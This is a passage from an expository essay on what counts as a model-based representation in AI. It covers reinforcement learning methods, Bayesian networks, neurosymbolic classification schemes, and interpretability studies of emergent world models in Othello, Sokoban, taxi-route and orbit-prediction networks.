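Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that this gap matters little in practice, because a neural network with a fixed number of layers can represent the value functions in that broader class. They construct a harder case in which each state contains a logical formula and a true-or-false setting for its variables. At the start, the agent can give up and receive a reward of ½. Otherwise it sets the variables one at a time and receives 1 if the formula is true.

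The rules are again simple, but to choose the best first action the agent has to know whether any setting of its variables makes the formula true, which is an NP-complete problem. A network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can represent the rules, but under a widely held assumption about computational complexity, no such network can represent the best policy or its values.

These results support Darwiche's claim that the function-based approach depends on finding a compact function. The model-based agent can store the rules compactly, but its task still isn't easy, because it has to solve the formula when it plans.

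The gap can also favor model-free methods. Suppose an agent sits in front of a television and gets a reward for pressing a green button. A model would have to predict the next picture, whereas the value of pressing the button never changes. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that learning a model can waste effort on unimportant parts of the environment.

Zhu and colleagues trained small networks of equal size to reproduce the transitions, rewards and Q-values in five simulated robot environments. The errors were much larger for the Q-values than for the transitions and rewards, which make up the model. Feng and Zhong found the same in four environments, with errors for the policy in between. The networks learned Q-values estimated by a trained agent rather than exact ones, so irregularities in those estimates may explain part of the difference.

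### Dyna and learning from imagined steps

Some algorithms keep both a model and a value function. Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1990, is the classic example. After each real step, it does three things:

1. It updates Q, just as Q-learning does.
2. It records the outcome in a model.
3. It picks states and actions from memory, asks the model what would happen, and updates Q again as though those steps were real.

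*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the model a "data amplifier" because it lets the agent learn more from each real step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent may learn to exploit the model's mistakes and adopt behaviour that works only in the model.

Moerland and colleagues class Dyna as model-based. Yet in its basic form, Dyna chooses actions by looking up Q, and the model only helps to train Q. If an engineer deleted the model after training, the agent would behave the same way but could no longer adapt quickly when something changed.

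Dyna is also very close to Q-learning with a replay buffer. When every action has one certain outcome, a tabular model can only return outcomes the agent has already observed, and the buffer stores those same outcomes, so both methods update Q from the same data. The methods differ when the model can generalise to actions the agent hasn't tried, as a neural network might.

### The successor representation

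Peter Dayan's successor representation, from 1993, stores something between a model and a value function. For each state s, it records how often the agent can expect to enter every other state s̃, counting later visits for less:

M(s, s̃) = E[Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = s̃)], starting from s₀ = s

The sum runs over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and the term 1(…) is 1 if the agent enters s̃ at that step and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also gives the matrix formula M = T(I − γT)⁻¹, where T contains the transition probabilities under the agent's current policy and I is the identity matrix.

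Take a robot that goes round three rooms, from A to B to C and back to A, with γ = ½. Starting in A, it enters B at once, which counts as 1. It then enters C, which counts as ½, and A, which counts as ¼. Its next visit to B counts as ⅛, and so on. Adding up all the visits gives:

| Starting room | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/7 | 8/7 | 4/7 |
| B | 4/7 | 2/7 | 8/7 |
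| C | 8/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |

The robot calculates the value of a room by multiplying the expected number of visits to each room by the reward for entering it, then adding the results. If entering C brings 7 points and the other rooms bring nothing, starting in A is worth 4/7 × 7 = 4. If somebody moves the points to B, that value becomes 8/7 × 7 = 8. The robot can calculate this without taking another step, whereas Q-learning would have to learn the new values from experience.

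A change to the doors, however, makes the old table wrong. If A now leads straight to C, and C still leads to A, the robot will never reach B again. With the points in B, starting in A is worth nothing, but the table still gives it a value of 8. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) notes that this kind of representation adapts only slowly to changes in the consequences of actions, because those consequences are built into it.

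The table is also accurate only if the robot keeps to its old policy. Suppose the points are in C and the robot can go round in either direction. The table gives A a value of 4, although a robot that always went the other way would get 8. *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) calls the successor representation a "precompiled" version of the model under a given policy.

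The robot here stores a model without using it. Anyone with the table M can recover the transition probabilities under the old policy by rearranging the formula to T = (I + γM)⁻¹M, so the robot's memory contains that information. But the robot never extracts it and never predicts a single next step.

### Values for learning and values for acting

Policy-gradient methods seem to store even less than Q-learning. They adjust a policy directly, and the trained agent chooses actions without looking up any values. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that such methods still need values in order to learn. The basic version, called REINFORCE, changes the policy's parameters θ in the direction

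Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Rₜ

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took, and Rₜ is the total discounted reward from that step onwards. Actions that led to more reward therefore become more likely. But Rₜ is itself an estimate of a value, namely the reward the agent can expect if it takes action aₜ in state sₜ and then follows its current policy.

The agent can't replace Rₜ with the immediate reward. A robot that has to cross an empty corridor to reach its charger gets no reward in the corridor, so immediate rewards would never teach it to go there. The replacement does work in tasks with a single choice and an immediate payoff, which are common in psychology experiments. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that this has misled people into thinking that policy-gradient methods work without values.

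Fox and Loewenstein call the values in REINFORCE "volatile" because the agent computes them for one episode and then discards them. Q-learning instead keeps its values and derives a policy from them whenever it has to act. It can also learn after each step, while REINFORCE has to remember whole episodes. Fox and Loewenstein conclude that an agent is an entire algorithm, including the procedures that update its network, and not only the network or table it keeps.

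Their argument concerns values, but it also applies to models. Dyna, for example, uses its model for learning but not for acting. The label "model-free" describes how a network was trained but doesn't specify what the trained network contains. Researchers have found signs of planning inside some agents trained with model-free algorithms.

### A matter of degree

Cases like these have led some researchers to treat the distinction as graded. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* calls it "not always sharp" and, like Moerland and colleagues, gives the replay buffer as an example. Neuroscientists have another reason to do so, since animals seem to need both quick habits and flexible plans. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) presents the successor representation as an intermediate method that animals might use. *How Sequential Interactive Processing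 Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum* proposes a range from habitual to controlled processing rather than two separate systems.

The formal definitions allow for degrees. An algorithm can use more or less memory, and the set G can provide more or less information about a state. A model can cover all or part of the environment, and MuZero's learned model only has to capture what matters for choosing good moves. A sharp boundary is still useful to theorists. Sun and colleagues needed one to prove anything about all model-free algorithms, but their proof doesn't require it to mark a natural division.

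A graded account needs a measure, and a sensible one is how much an agent must relearn when the rewards or transitions change. An agent with a Q-table needs new experience after either change. An agent with a successor representation can reuse it when the rewards change, at least while the old policy remains a good one. An agent with a transition model needs only the corrected entries and time to plan.

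Ranking the methods by memory can give a different order. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the successor representation stores a million numbers, compared with 10,000 for a Q-table and 10 million for a full transition table. If outcomes are deterministic, however, a list of next states needs only 10,000 entries and is more flexible than the successor representation. An agent's position between model-free and model-based can therefore depend on the measure used.

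## Whether the six properties mark out one kind of representation

Researchers do not agree on which familiar representations are model-based. They have put Bayesian networks on both sides of the line, sometimes within one paper, and differential equations and ordinary text are similarly hard to classify. This suggests that the six properties van Harmelen and ten Teije listed in 2019 do not usually occur together, as they would need to for the list to serve as a definition of "model-based".

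### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect variables. Each variable also has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, gives an example with five variables. The season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. The probability of any combination is

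P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

If there are four seasons and every other variable is yes-or-no, the tables need 17 independent numbers, while a list of all 64 combinations would need 63.

Pearl calls a Bayesian network a model of the environment. He contrasts it with logic, rule-based systems and neural networks, which he regards as models of the reasoning process. He therefore groups logic with neural networks, but the 2019 examples of model-based representations start with logic and also include graphical models, the family to which Bayesian networks belong. Geffner counts both Bayesian networks and planning problems among the models that solvers accept.

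*A Neurosymbolic Approach for Explainable Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Singh, Tenali and colleagues, 2026) uses a Bayesian network as the symbolic half of its system. The study analysed 162 recordings of people naming as many words as they could in a minute. Neural networks transcribe the recordings and extract the words, and the Bayesian network relates cognitive impairment to measures such as speech rate.

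Other researchers put Bayesian networks next to neural networks. In 2018, Pearl named the two together as ways to compute P(y | x), at the level of association, where he calls inference "model-free". De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, divide systems that combine logic with learning into a logic function l and a belief function b. For a finite number of possible situations ω, the system evaluates a sentence φ by adding up

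F(φ) = Σ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω)

Their example sentence is that anyone who is happy has coffee or a publication. Suppose a neural network is given a picture of a mathematics department and assigns independent probabilities of 0.5 to happiness, 0.4 to coffee and 0.1 to a publication. The sentence is false only if somebody is happy but has neither coffee nor a publication, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.27, so F is 0.73. The sentence belongs to the logic side and the probabilities to the belief side. De Smet and De Raedt allow either a neural network or a graphical model to supply the beliefs, so a Bayesian network here belongs to the belief side.

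Van Bekkum and colleagues classify Bayesian networks as statistical models, alongside neural networks. But when comparing their scheme with another survey, they write that directed and undirected graphical models both fall under their "semantic model" component, and a Bayesian network is a directed graphical model. Perhaps they had in mind hybrid systems in which logical formulas generate the graph, but they don't say so, and they kept both passages in the journal version. De Boer, Smit and colleagues (2025) extended the scheme in *Design Patterns for Large Language Model Based Neuro-Symbolic Systems* and gave large language models and Bayesian networks as their two examples of statistical models.

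The pavement network fits the 2021 definitions of both a statistical model, which specifies a mathematical relationship involving random variables, and a semantic model, which represents concepts and the relationships between them. As Darwiche points out, probabilistic reasoning assigns numbers to propositions, so a representation can have both numbers and symbols.

Pearl's two statements are easier to reconcile, because in 2018 he put *causal* Bayesian networks one level higher, at the level of interventions. Causal networks differ from other Bayesian networks in what their arrows mean. As with the two coins that always match, a network with an arrow from rain to wetness and one with the arrow reversed can fit the same records equally well.

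If somebody hoses the pavement down, the first network leaves the probability of rain unchanged, while the second wrongly raises it if one reads its arrow as a cause. Both are valid Bayesian networks because, as Pearl notes, the arrows can encode which variables are independent without following causes. "Bayesian network" is the name of a format, and one can't tell from the format alone whether a particular network mirrors its subject.

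### Differential equations and text

A cup of tea cools according to

dT/dt = −k(T − R)

where T is its temperature, R is the temperature of the room and k depends on the cup. With k = 0.05 per minute, tea at 80°C in a room at 20°C will be at about 42°C after 20 minutes. For a cup left outdoors at 5°C, one changes R and gets about 33°C. The equation names the relevant quantities, mirrors how they depend on one another, and answers questions about situations that nobody has tried. It is also about quantities that are real-valued, continuous and differentiable, which are the very features that the 2019 definition of "discrete" excludes.

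Van Bekkum and colleagues nevertheless classify differential equations as semantic models, along with ontologies and rule bases. De Boer and colleagues later omit these equations from their examples of semantic models, though perhaps only to shorten the list. Samadi and Schuppert (2026), in *From Hybrid Mechanistic–Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI*, offer a reason for the 2021 classification. They study systems such as a bioreactor model, in which fixed equations express the conservation of mass and a fitted function supplies the cells' growth rate. Using De Smet and De Raedt's scheme, they assign the equations to language and logic and the growth rate to belief. They argue that a physical law holds however much data one has, whereas a belief should depend on the data. Their distinction is therefore between what engineers assume and what they estimate, regardless of continuity.

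Text poses the opposite problem. Most people would say it consists of discrete symbols, yet every version of this scheme from 2019 to 2025 classifies it as data. But van Bekkum and colleagues include labels, which they describe as short descriptions, in their list of symbols. Under this scheme, the words "red bicycle" are a symbol if they label a photograph but data if they occur in a story.

Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) keep this classification and show its use in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to connect language models to rule engines. In one example, a language model reads a contract and reports that the customer is Acme AG, quoting the words that support this. A program checks that the quotation occurs in the contract, and a rule determines whether the system accepts the report as a fact. Handschuh and colleagues treat even a rule written by a language model as data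 until it passes a check. The check doesn't change the rule's text, but the engine will now run it. As with the detective's photographs, whether the string is "data" or a "symbol" depends on what the system does with it.

### Six cases

The table below scores six cases on each property. The street map is on paper, and the tensor product vector is Smolensky's grid of numbers for "John loves the girl". A random forest is a large collection of decision trees that vote on an answer. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient is over 60. A program chooses the questions by fitting each tree to a random part of the data.

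"Disputed" means that the answer depends on how one reads the definition. "Open" means that it depends on what experiments find inside the network.

| Case | Compositional | Referential | Homologous | Interpretable | Symbolic | Discrete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential equation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Street map | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
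| Large random forest | Yes | Disputed | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Knowledge graph with millions of facts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Tensor product vector | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | No | No |
| Trained language model | Open | Open | Open | No | No | No |

The reasons for the disputed scores are as follows:

- *Differential equation.* It is a string of separate signs, but the signs stand for continuous quantities.
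- *Street map.* The names and junctions are discrete symbols, while the lengths and bends vary continuously and do the work of numbers.
- *Random forest.* A question about age refers to something in the world, but a cut-off such as 61.5 years may reflect only an accident of the sample. Anyone can follow one path through one tree, but 500 trees with 1,000 end points each amount to half a million rules. The rules are symbolic in form and numerical in content. Van Harmelen and ten Teije count decision-tree learning as producing symbolic output, and van Bekkum and colleagues group it with deep learning.
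- *Knowledge graph.* A person can read and trace any single fact. Reading ten million of them at one per second would take nearly four months without a break.
- *Tensor product vector.* Exchanging the lovers corresponds to a simple operation on the grid, but its rows and columns match nothing in the scene. It is readable only to someone who has the list of vectors for John, the girl and their roles.

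Several scores in the table depend on a generous reading of the definitions. The 2019 definition of "referential" requires symbols, so read literally, it covers only representations that are at least partly symbolic, and the tensor product vector would fail. In the table, a representation is instead scored as referential if it has parts that stand for things. The definition of "compositional" is so weak that no case clearly fails it.

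Even so, a representation can have some of the properties and lack others. The forest is discrete but doesn't mirror its subject, because the order of its questions reflects what predicted well in a sample and need not follow how a disease develops. The tensor product vector is compositional and referential without being symbolic or discrete. The map and the equation mirror their subjects very well, and any doubts about them concern their format.

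### Format, world and reader

The six properties are of different types, so it would be surprising if they always occurred together. "Symbolic", "discrete" and, for the most part, "compositional" describe a representation's format. "Referential" and "homologous" describe its relation to the world, and "interpretable" describes its relation to a human reader.

How well a representation mirrors its subject, how easily people can interpret it, and what format it takes can each change separately. If a town builds a bypass, its existing street map mirrors the town less well, though the map itself hasn't changed. A visitor who can't read Greek will find a map of Athens harder to interpret than a resident does. Converting a map into a table of coordinates changes its format and makes it harder for most people to interpret, but the table still matches the streets.

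Programs that predict missing facts in a knowledge graph make a similar conversion. They turn each entry into a vector and look for patterns in how the vectors are arranged. Van Bekkum and colleagues classify the graph as semantic and the vectors as statistical, although both represent the same people and places.

The list probably looked natural in 2019 because people had written most explicit models by hand. Someone who writes a model will choose a notation that people can read, use separate signs for separate things, and arrange the signs to match the subject. Hand-written models therefore tend to have most of the six properties. Training a network to reduce its errors doesn't favor readability in the same way, so the properties are less likely to occur together in a network.

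### Four ways to use the term

The strictest option is to require all six properties. Logical theories and small knowledge graphs would qualify, and anyone who learned that a system was model-based would know a great deal about it. But Bayesian networks would fail because their tables hold real numbers, even though van Harmelen and ten Teije included graphical models among their examples. A knowledge graph would also stop being a model once it grew too large for people to survey.

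A second option is to pick one core property. Darwiche comes close to this when he says that a function fitted to the balloon and the lever is not a model because it doesn't capture the mechanism. If the core property is being homologous, then the equation, the map and the knowledge graph are models, the forest isn't, and the language model's status has to be settled by experiment. This classification is sensible, but proponents of the other views would each choose a different core, and someone would still have to say which relations a model must mirror. Whether a Bayesian network counts as a model would depend on its arrows, so classifying one about pavements would require knowledge of pavements. A sharper criterion can also give the wrong answer. The memory test in reinforcement learning, for example, classifies a planner with a complete model as "model-free".

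One could instead treat the properties as a cluster, so that a representation is model-based if it has enough of them and no single one is essential. This fits how people talk and allows borderline cases. With a threshold of four, the equation, the map and the knowledge graph pass however one settles the disputes, while the forest could have anywhere from two to five properties and the tensor product vector from two to four. The language model can have at most three, so its format and poor readability would rule it out even if experiments showed that it mirrored the world in detail. A lower threshold would avoid this, but the list gives no reason to choose one number over another.

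A cluster is most useful when some of its properties are good evidence for the rest. This is true of hand-written models, for the reasons above. Nobody has established that it is true of trained networks, where people most want to make such inferences. For example, they might find that a network mirrors its subject and hope that this means people can understand the network.

The last option is to drop the term and report each property separately. A researcher would write that a network's states are referential and that nobody has tested whether they recombine, rather than that the network has or lacks a model. Such reports are longer, and they don't suit a designer who needs one label for each box in a diagram. They would also have to specify the level of description and, for "interpretable", who must be able to interpret the representation. But each property can have its own test, and a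 negative result for one doesn't rule out the others. For trained networks this seems the best choice, while "model-based" is still useful shorthand for hand-written systems.

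## Whether networks trained without a model build one

A network may learn a description of its subject even if its training doesn't explicitly require one, provided that the description is an efficient way to get the outputs right. Researchers can test this best in games and simulations, where they know the true state at every moment and can compare it with the network's activations.

### A board recovered from lists of moves

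The method comes from work on Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the mover's colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it a board or the rules.

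*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that probes recovered the whole board from the network's activations. When the researchers edited the activations to change the board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) points out that some of the edited boards could never arise in ordinary play, so the network can't simply have been recalling games. But the original probes were nonlinear and might have computed the board themselves. Later work showed that a linear probe is enough if it labels discs "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, instead of black and white.

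Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how accurately the board could be predicted from the moves without computing flips. A classifier given who had placed each disc, but not the flips, got 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white reached only 74%, so its success is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 99%, against 81% for the same kind of classifier, which is strong evidence that the network does track them.

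Other follow-ups broadened the finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and reported that all of them learned the board layout. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on more than one set of rules and found that probes fitted to one game could also be used to edit the network's representation of the board in another. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, examined whether the original network represents the rules as well as the board. The network gives illegal moves a low probability, though it rises during a game, to about 7% at move 58. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move had broken. Cao and colleagues have not yet tested whether the network uses this information.

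### A puzzle agent that plans

The Othello network only has to predict legal moves. An agent that has to choose good moves is a harder test, and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. The paper's agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

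The agent learned by model-free training over 250 million moves. It received rewards for getting boxes onto targets and never had to predict the next state of the board. It solves 97.3% of levels it has not seen. Its activations are laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, and it runs through the layers three times before each move.

Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read two facts about each square:

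- from which direction the agent will next step onto it, if ever;
- in which direction the agent will next push a box off it, if ever.

The right answers are known only after the agent has finished the level, so a successful probe decodes information about the future. Each of the smallest probes has 160 parameters and takes as input only the 32 numbers for one square. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on the raw board.

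Most squares are never used again, so a probe could get high accuracy by always answering "never". Bush and colleagues therefore scored each of the five possible answers separately, combining how often the probe gave an answer correctly with how many of the true cases it found, and averaged the five scores. A perfect probe scores 1. Averaging their scores for the second layer gives:

| What the probe sees | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
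|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Raw board, 3 × 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations, 3 × 3 squares | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The raw board is a weak baseline because a single square contains almost no information about where boxes will go. The comparison shows that the network has gathered information from across the board and stored it at the square it concerns. Including activations from a wider area adds little.

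The researchers also tested the rival idea that the agent stores its plan as a list of actions, such as "left, left, up". Probes trained on all of a layer's activations to predict the action a given number of steps ahead did only somewhat better than probes trained on the raw board. The plan seems to be stored as a route marked on the board.

### Plans that change before the agent moves

A marked route could still be a habit the network has learned for boards that look a certain way. Bush and colleagues called it planning only if the agent also evaluated its plans by predicting their consequences and the plans influenced what it did.

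For evaluation, the researchers watched how the decoded routes changed while the network was computing. In one level, the first route sent a box down a short corridor, where it would block the way to another box and target. After a few more rounds of computation, the route took a longer way around. In other levels, two boxes were first routed to the same target, then one was rerouted to a different target. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met, and several often grew at once. The agent also formed routes for boards on which it was absent, and it changed its routes when the researchers added a wall partway through a level.

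These examples were selected and require interpretation. In a more systematic test, the researchers forced the agent to stand still for up to five steps, which gave it time to compute. They built levels in which the obvious first push seals off a corridor with another box and target at the far end. The agent solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This would be expected if the agent searches backward from the far end, and it is hard to explain as a habit triggered by the look of the board.

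Bush and colleagues tested for influence on behaviour by intervening on the agent's activations. They designed 200 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, and another 200 in which the agent could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the shorter option. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

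| Layer edited | Agent's path | Random vectors | Box's route | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors, which were similar in length to the probe's, sometimes worked too, though their results varied widely. Although the interventions could spoil the agent's play, similar edits also let it solve levels from another set that it otherwise never solves without extra time.

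There is similar evidence from agents of other sizes, from a different type of network and, in preliminary results, from a simplified Pac-Man. However, Sokoban suits a network whose activations are laid out like a grid, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.

### A rule for movement in the weights

If the activations hold the plan for one level, the weights should hold whatever is true of every level, such as where a push to the right takes a box. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found part of this in another Sokoban network of the same design. They did not need probes to interpret the activations, because for many of the 32 numbers stored at each square, a high value means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction.

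The weights that connect these numbers extend a route one square at a time. A mark for "push right" on one square produces a mark for "push right" on the next, which is where the push would move the box. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along the route and erase it, so another route can replace it. When two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

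Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned transition model. The weights encode how a move changes a position, the same kind of fact that a programmer would write into a planner. The description is incomplete, since the researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 sets of numbers, but it let them predict the effect of a change to the weights. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40 × 40 level.

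Editing the numbers for the agent's own movements changed its next action as intended in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for edits based on probes. The probes had given weight to numbers that merely correlated with the plan.

Besides planning, networks have learned other abilities that nobody designed into them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that trained on many related choice tasks and could then adapt to new ones with their weights fixed. Slow learning in the weights had produced a second, faster learning procedure in the activations.

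### Good directions from an impossible map

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and colleagues. They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, each consisting of a starting point, a destination and a sequence of turns. On the usual tests, the networks proposed a legal next turn almost every time, and probes could read the current intersection with over 90% accuracy.

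The researchers then tested whether the networks' answers were consistent with any single map. Suppose two journeys take different streets to the same corner and have the same destination. The same continuations are possible from there, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same ones for both. A network trained on shortest routes did so in only about a tenth of cases. If the journeys have reached different corners, a network with a coherent map should accept some continuations for one and not the other. The trained network often missed these differences too.

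Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the map that a network's routes implied. It contained streets that don't exist, including some with impossible orientations and some that would have to pass over others. These errors made it harder to recover from detours. When the researchers forced the network trained on shortest routes to make a random legal turn one time in a hundred, its share of valid journeys fell from nearly all to about two thirds.

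These tests are demanding because a single wrong turn makes the whole journey a failure. A network that gets each turn right 99.9% of the time will complete only about 90% of 100-turn journeys without a mistake. But the strictness of the tests can't explain why failures increased so sharply after detours.

The training data made a large difference. Networks trained on random walks through the city handled detours far better than those trained on shortest routes, though they still failed the first consistency test about half the time. Othello shows the same pattern. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa's team found that a network trained on championship games often treated the same board differently depending on how the game had reached it. Replacing a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones led to mostly invalid games. The network trained on random games didn't have this weakness.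 Expert games and shortest routes cover a narrow range of situations, so a network may predict them well from local regularities. Random play keeps producing unfamiliar positions, so a network benefits from tracking the board itself.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues took the question to physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the positions of planets almost perfectly. The same positions follow from Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force between two bodies is proportional to

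m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers wanted to know whether the network had learned anything like this law.

They then trained the network a little further to predict the forces on the planets. A network that already represented the masses and distances should have learned this quickly, but its predictions were poor. The researchers then used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The formula for the network's forces made no physical sense, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when applied to a predictor that had access to the true state.

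One objection is that the network didn't need forces, because an accurate description of ellipses is enough to extend an orbit. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Such a network would have a model of the paths but not of their cause. Whether that model counts as "wrong" depends on which relations it was meant to preserve, as with the robot whose three zones worked for some moves and not for others. The further training is also an indirect test, since a network might encode the masses in a form that a brief round of training doesn't reveal.

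Even if the objection is right, a practical problem remains. Adding a heavy planet to one of the systems would make Kepler's ellipses a poor description of the orbits, while Newton's law would still apply. In the same study, an Othello network tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves, so a network may keep only the distinctions its training task requires.

### What a capable agent must encode

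Jonathan Richens and colleagues study when a network has to learn a model in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025). They prove that anyone who can give an agent enough different goals and watch what it does can work out how the agent's environment responds to actions.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other. A goal can be a sequence of up to n smaller goals, or a choice between two such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

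The proof turns the agent's choices into measurements. Take the robot from the ring of rooms, whose wheels slip one time in ten, and suppose it has a red and a blue button. A researcher offers it a choice:

- press red, and then succeed in at most k of 50 attempts to move from room 1 to room 2;
- press blue, and then succeed in more than k of them.

The most likely results lie around 45 successes. For k = 44 a capable robot presses blue, because more than 44 successes is the more likely outcome, and for k = 45 it presses red. The researcher tries different values of k to find where the robot switches, and concludes that the move works about 45/50 = 0.9 of the time, without the robot having to report a probability. Repeating this for other moves gives the whole table of transitions.

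For a true probability P, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In the example, each attempt counts as two smaller goals (getting into position and making the move) and the button counts as one, so n = 101. With P = 0.9 and a perfect agent, the error is at most √(0.18/100), or about 0.04. The estimate gets more accurate as goals get longer and less accurate as the agent fails more often. A companion theorem shows that if an agent pursues only immediate goals, its behaviour need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities.

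Richens and colleagues thereby improve on an older result. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) proved that the simplest device that keeps some quantity as steady as possible always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. They called this mapping from states to responses a model. By that standard, a thermostat that turns on the heating below 18 degrees has a model of the room, although it predicts nothing. The newer theorem recovers predictions about the effects of actions, which belong to the second level of Pearl's hierarchy.

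The theorem shows less about the inside of an agent. A researcher can recover the model from the agent's behaviour by asking many questions and counting the answers, but the agent may have no component that stores the number 0.9. An enormous table listing the right first action for every goal would satisfy the theorem. Darwiche's point about compactness suggests that no real agent could store such a table, but that point is not part of the proof.

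The assumptions are also strong. Few agents face goals such as "succeed at most 44 times out of 50", and most see only part of their environment. The Sokoban agent has a single goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. In experiments with small artificial environments, Richens and colleagues still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed badly at some goals. That suggests the result can hold under weaker assumptions than the proof uses.

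### A built-in model that stays close to home

DeepMind designed MuZero, by contrast, with a learned model and a search procedure that uses it. One part of the network turns the current position into a list of numbers, a second predicts how an action changes these numbers, and a third estimates the reward, the value of the position and which moves are likely to be good. Training compares only these estimates with what happened in play, so the numbers do not have to describe the board.

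Studies of MuZero's learned model found it rather limited. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries et al., 2021) used the model to look several steps ahead and compared its internal states with those that the network computes from the real situations. The two diverged. *What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He et al., 2023) used the model to predict how much reward various policies would earn. The predictions were good for policies close to the one MuZero had been following, and worse the more a policy differed from it.

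This limits how much planning can help. Search is meant to find a better policy than the current one, but a better policy may require actions whose outcomes the model predicts unreliably. He and colleagues found that MuZero partly avoids the problem because its learned policy steers the search towards familiar actions, where the predictions are good. Like the successor representation, the model is tied to an old policy. Under any definition based on the algorithm, MuZero is still model-based, and the Sokoban agent is model-free even though it seems to contain a rule for how boxes move.

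### What "explicit" means

Bush and colleagues list MuZero among the agents with an "explicit" world model, whereas Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write that it learns an "implicit" one. They use the terms differently but don't disagree about how MuZero works. Bush and colleagues call a model explicit if it depends more on handcrafted parts than on learned ones, and MuZero's designers set aside a part of the network for prediction. Zidan and colleagues call the model implicit because this part predicts only what matters for planning.

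On the first usage, a network can't develop an explicit model by itself, however well it represents its subject. "Explicit" is therefore a poor word for stating the dispute, because it settles the answer in advance. David Kirsh proposed an alternative in *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990). He argued that explicitness depends on how easily a system can get at the information and use it, rather than on whether one can see it written down, as people tend to think.

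Explicitness is a matter of degree, and it depends on the information and who is using it. A printed telephone directory, for example, makes it easy to find a given person's number, but finding the person who has a given number could mean reading every page. The directory contains both pieces of information, but only the first is explicit. Sorting the directory by number would make it easy to find the person but hard to find the number.

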